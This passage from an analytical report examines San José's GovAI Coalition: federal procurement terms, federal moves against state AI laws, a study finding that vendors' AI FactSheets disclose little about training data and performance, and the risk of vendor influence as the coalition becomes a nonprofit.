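Lawyers also encouraged other local governments to borrow federal contract terms. Best Best & Krieger's *Federal Guidelines for the Responsible Acquisition of AI* recommended adapting the terms in OMB's 2024 memorandum, including notice of new features, incident reports and limits on training with agency data. The firm expected vendors to redesign their products for federal buyers, which would let cities benefit from standards they hadn't negotiated. The coalition works on much the same theory, but the federal government is a far larger customer. The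 alert doesn't show that any city took the advice, and OMB withdrew the memorandum within months, though a city that had already copied the terms into a signed contract would still have them.

### Federal action against state AI laws

The federal government could also override local rules. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to pre-empt them. Under the order, the draft must not propose pre-empting state laws on governments' own procurement and use of AI, but the order doesn't expressly exempt those laws from the lawsuits.

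Purchasing has become part of the dispute, though California's procurement rules are still a less obvious target than laws that regulate private companies directly, since the state is choosing how to spend its own money. Newsom's March 2026 order tells the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will help its departments keep buying from that company.

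In September 2026 the State of California was still complaining of "inaction by Congress" on AI, which suggests that the procurement exception had not yet become law. The exception also mentions state governments but not cities, so San José would have to argue that it covers cities too.

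## Do vendors disclose enough, and are they too close to the coalition?

The coalition's FactSheet covers far more than California's six-item form did, but it only helps a city if vendors answer it properly. They mostly don't, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the first study of completed FactSheets.

The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers rated the answers independently, then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology that runs from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific, substantive information). The rubric measures how much a vendor reveals, so a detailed but false answer could still score well.

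### What vendors write

Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got a 2 and seven got a 3. On performance, no vendor got a 3, and 21 forms gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a figure. (Elsewhere the paper reports that 22 forms got the lowest evaluation score.)

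Two answers about internal productivity chatbots show the difference. One vendor wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. That answer received a score of 1. The other vendor said it measures precision, meaning whether an answer is correct and addresses what the user asked, and gave its current score as 79.5% and its target as 90%.

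A city can use the second answer. It can expect roughly one response in five to fall short, have staff check the output, and ask later whether the figure has improved. But the answer still scored only a 2, because the vendor didn't explain how it ran the test, and an easy set of questions would have produced a higher figure.

The training data answers varied just as much. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its datasets "with proprietary methods". Another, the maker of an AI writing tool, disclosed that it trains on a random sample of text from individual free accounts, after removing identifying details. That answer scored a 3, and it would matter to any city whose employees sign up for free tools on their own.

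Some vendors answered the performance question with marketing figures. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate. Cities can be just as vague. Macasero writes in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that San José reports 97% accuracy for AI cameras that look for potholes, parking violations and illegal dumping. A single figure for such different tasks gives residents little idea of what the cameras get wrong.

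These 39 forms may well be better than average, since their vendors chose to take part. The low scores are hard to dismiss as the work of opponents, because Kuehnert and colleagues did the research in partnership with the coalition's leadership, volunteered in the coalition throughout the project and shared interim findings with members. The Center for Democracy and Technology is also on friendly terms with the coalition, and one of its analysts spoke at the coalition's 2025 summit.

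### Why the answers are thin

Vendors told the researchers that anything they write to a government may become public, since competitors can request it under public-records laws. "Everything's FOIAed," complained one vendor, apparently the head of a one-person company, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another didn't want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge".

The coalition also publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. The vendor who worried about records requests also wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form. Some agency staff had similar priorities. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

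Many vendors also build on models from other companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and can't see what data went into them or how the developer licensed it. Several participants suggested changing the form, for example by adding a list of common models to choose from.

Secrecy and dependence on other companies don't really explain why performance results are missing, though they account better for other gaps. A company that builds on GPT-4 can't describe OpenAI's training data, but it can test its own chatbot on the questions residents ask. Competitors also learn little about how a product works from its error rate. More likely, some vendors haven't run a proper test, and others see no advantage in publishing a mediocre result when a rival has just written "high accuracy".

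The coalition gave vendors little reason to improve their disclosures. Kuehnert and colleagues found that its internal review focused mainly on whether a form was complete and left each agency to judge the quality and accuracy of the answers. Many agencies lack the expertise to make that judgment.

The study provides less evidence about the biggest technology companies, because all nine vendor interviewees worked for firms with 200 employees or fewer. A small firm may leave out test results because it has nobody to run the tests, but that wouldn't explain the same omission by a company the size of Microsoft.

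### Starting a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a useful way to start a conversation with a vendor, but a poor way to judge a product. They warn that such documents can give an appearance of disclosure without offering anything an agency can verify. A FactSheet could therefore make a purchase look better vetted than it was. Still, the researchers don't conclude from the scores that the form has failed or that vendors are acting in bad faith.

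For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". That answer is almost useless as evidence, but a city can follow up by asking who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that did its best with the form because it trusted the agency not to use the answers as a "gotcha". In TechBetter's *New research*, a summary of the study, co-author Ravit Dotan advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation with the vendor.

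This is sensible advice for an agency faced with a vague form, but there is little evidence that the conversations produce better information. The researchers relied on what interviewees remembered and didn't follow purchases to see what vendors eventually revealed. Rebecca, the IT director in the earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, protected the city by refusing the purchase. The study's partnership with the coalition is also more concerning here than for the scores, because this is the most favourable interpretation of a disappointing result.

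Residents may also miss information if vendors save their substantive answers for calls with the city. Residents can read a FactSheet in the city's public inventory, but they can't listen to the calls.

One possible fix is a short public form with a fuller confidential one, and the researchers recommend designing disclosures with different audiences in mind. But it isn't clear that vendors would write more in confidence, because the researchers pooled the scores for the 39 forms, which included both public and access-restricted ones. Public records requests might also expose the confidential version.

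Another option is to ask vendors for a specific number, which they can't answer with a general statement about their values. The paper points to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies measures such as the impact ratio. This ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects people from one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. The paper leaves open whether stricter rules like these lead to better disclosure.

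The coalition has also considered certifying products. The researchers asked interviewees about a stamp of approval, possibly with several levels, based on the quality of a vendor's FactSheet. They advise against basing certification on FactSheets alone. This is probably the paper's most important recommendation, because two companies selling equally biased products could receive different certifications if one wrote a better FactSheet.

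Agencies already rely on outside certifications for security and general business practices, but no comparable certification exists for bias or model behaviour. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest combining the FactSheet with independent audits, system tests and trial runs in a controlled setting. They also suggest that agencies tell each other how past purchases turned out. Sharing this information would cost much less than an audit, and the coalition is well placed to organise it.

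### Where vendors meet the coalition

The criticism that vendors are too close to the coalition amounts to a charge of vendor capture, in which companies shape the standards that are supposed to hold them to account. Vendors have plenty of opportunities to do this, since the coalition opened to companies in 2024 and more than 50 now take part in its activities.

The GovAI Coalition has six committees. Its Industry Relations Committee holds weekly meetings that bring vendors and public buyers together, and its Use Cases Committee runs what the coalition advertised in August 2025 as "exciting demos co-presented by agencies and vendors". These demos can be useful because a city employee can explain what went wrong as well as what worked, but presenting with a public official also gives the vendor some credibility.

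To enter the registry, vendors make a pledge. In the version on the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information* form, which a newer form has since replaced, they promise to maintain a FactSheet, follow the coalition's responsible AI practices, and proactively share information so that agencies can be open with residents about their use of AI. The pledge mentions no penalty for breaking it.

The registry held more than 50 FactSheets in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kuehnert and colleagues that hundreds of vendors use the form. The coalition needs more vendors to sign up, so it has a reason to keep them happy. The researchers' interview script described the Industry Relations committee's goal as a marketplace where "amazing vendors like you!" could gain recognition from potential customers. It also asked vendors how they would redesign the FactSheet. Asking this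 is not improper, and a list of common models would probably make the answers clearer. But while the coalition is trying to recruit vendors, it may find it awkward to tell them that their forms are poor.

The annual summit brings in commercial interests more directly. The City of San José's *GovAI Coalition Summit* page lists the city and the coalition as hosts of the first two summits and Government Technology as a production partner, but Government Technology describes itself as the host. Its parent company, e.Republic, advertises the event with a sponsor's testimonial praising the "quality of engagement". According to Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025*, the programme included a keynote from a Deloitte executive and a session moderated by a Deloitte employee called "Deloitte's Use of Anthropic Generative AI Across Government".

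The next summit runs from 9 to 11 December 2026. GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists one sponsor, Granicus, which sells software to governments. GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* lists only Amazon Web Services as a sponsor. Either list could be incomplete.

Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists two Granicus employees on the programme. One is on a panel about when agencies should build their own software or buy it, a question in which a software company has a stake. The other will discuss AI agents in a session where attendees receive the coalition's draft framework for governing such agents. Speaking in that session doesn't mean that Granicus helped write the framework.

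The summit's last day is a town hall open only to government staff, and it includes a discussion of the coalition's future. Agencies can therefore compare vendors and argue about priorities without any vendors present.

### Becoming a nonprofit

San José's council voted unanimously on 7 April 2026 to approve the coalition's move to nonprofit status. The $150,000 grant for the move comes from the Packard Foundation, whose *City of San Jose* grant listing dates the award to 2025 and describes it as 12 months of "core support". Other foundations were interested in donating but reluctant to do so while the coalition remained government-backed, according to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight. Supporters also want paid staff to take over some of the volunteers' work.

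The coalition's conversion to a nonprofit is probably still under way. In April, San José's CIO, Khaled Tawfik, expected it to obtain 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities, in about nine months, or around early January 2027. Until then, it was to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that receives and manages money on its behalf. There is no public sign that the coalition has received the exemption. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition plans to give an update at the December summit.

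How the nonprofit plans to raise money matters more for vendor capture than its legal form. Macasero reports that it intends to earn income from grants, paid events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Foundation money would make it less dependent on vendors, but $150,000 won't pay for many staff for long. The volunteers who drafted the original templates had government salaries, which didn't depend on whether vendors liked the questions. If sponsors pay the staff who revise the FactSheet, those staff will have a reason to avoid annoying the sponsors. The coalition could reduce this risk by limiting how much it takes from any one company, or by using sponsorship only for events.

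The board will still consist of government officials, but they will serve as individuals, and no city will have a reserved seat. Until now, its members have been agencies such as San Diego and TriMet, the Portland area's transit authority, with San José as chair. The change reduces San José's control over the coalition, but it also means that an agency can't simply replace a board member whose decisions it dislikes.

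The new organisation will also need a rule for board members who leave government to work for a vendor. Such moves happen in this field. Nadia Hansen, who spoke for Salesforce at the 2025 summit, was previously the chief information officer of Clark County, Nevada.

### Exposure and proof

In 2024 a member of the public asked whether the GovAI Coalition would check its processes for conflicts of interest. The coalition replied that it regularly reported its work on its website and would keep holding public meetings. It added that although companies could now join, it was "still led by government practitioners, for government practitioners".

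In that reply, the coalition didn't answer the question, promise any analysis, or mention any requirement for members to declare financial interests or stay out of decisions that affect them. In the same set of answers, it said that its committees would do most of the work and that documents would become public "when they become more mature". Outsiders can therefore read a finished template but can't easily find out whether a vendor asked for changes to the draft.

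The coalition has some safeguards. Its board consists of public officials, and the agencies that sign its membership letter can vote on its leadership. It also has a code of conduct, and in November 2024 it reminded members that it would remove solicitations and advertisements (GovAI Coalition, 2024). Removing them keeps sales pitches out of members' discussions but doesn't limit the influence a sponsor might gain by paying for an event.

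All of this shows that vendors could influence the coalition, but not that they have. No named critic seems to have publicly accused the coalition of capture, and there is no documented case of it weakening a template at a vendor's request. Kuehnert and colleagues regularly attended the Industry Relations meetings and report no such case, although they didn't treat the meetings as study data and weren't investigating capture. The FactSheet had 23 questions at launch, and so did the completed forms that Kuehnert and colleagues scored. This is only weak evidence in the coalition's favour, since the coalition could have softened the wording without removing a question.

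Vendors may not have needed to lobby for easier questions, because they could answer the existing ones vaguely and still appear in the registry. Vendors will be more tempted to lobby if the coalition starts scoring their answers or awarding badges for them, especially if the companies it scores also sponsor it. The coalition could make any lobbying much easier to spot by publishing draft templates with vendors' comments on them.
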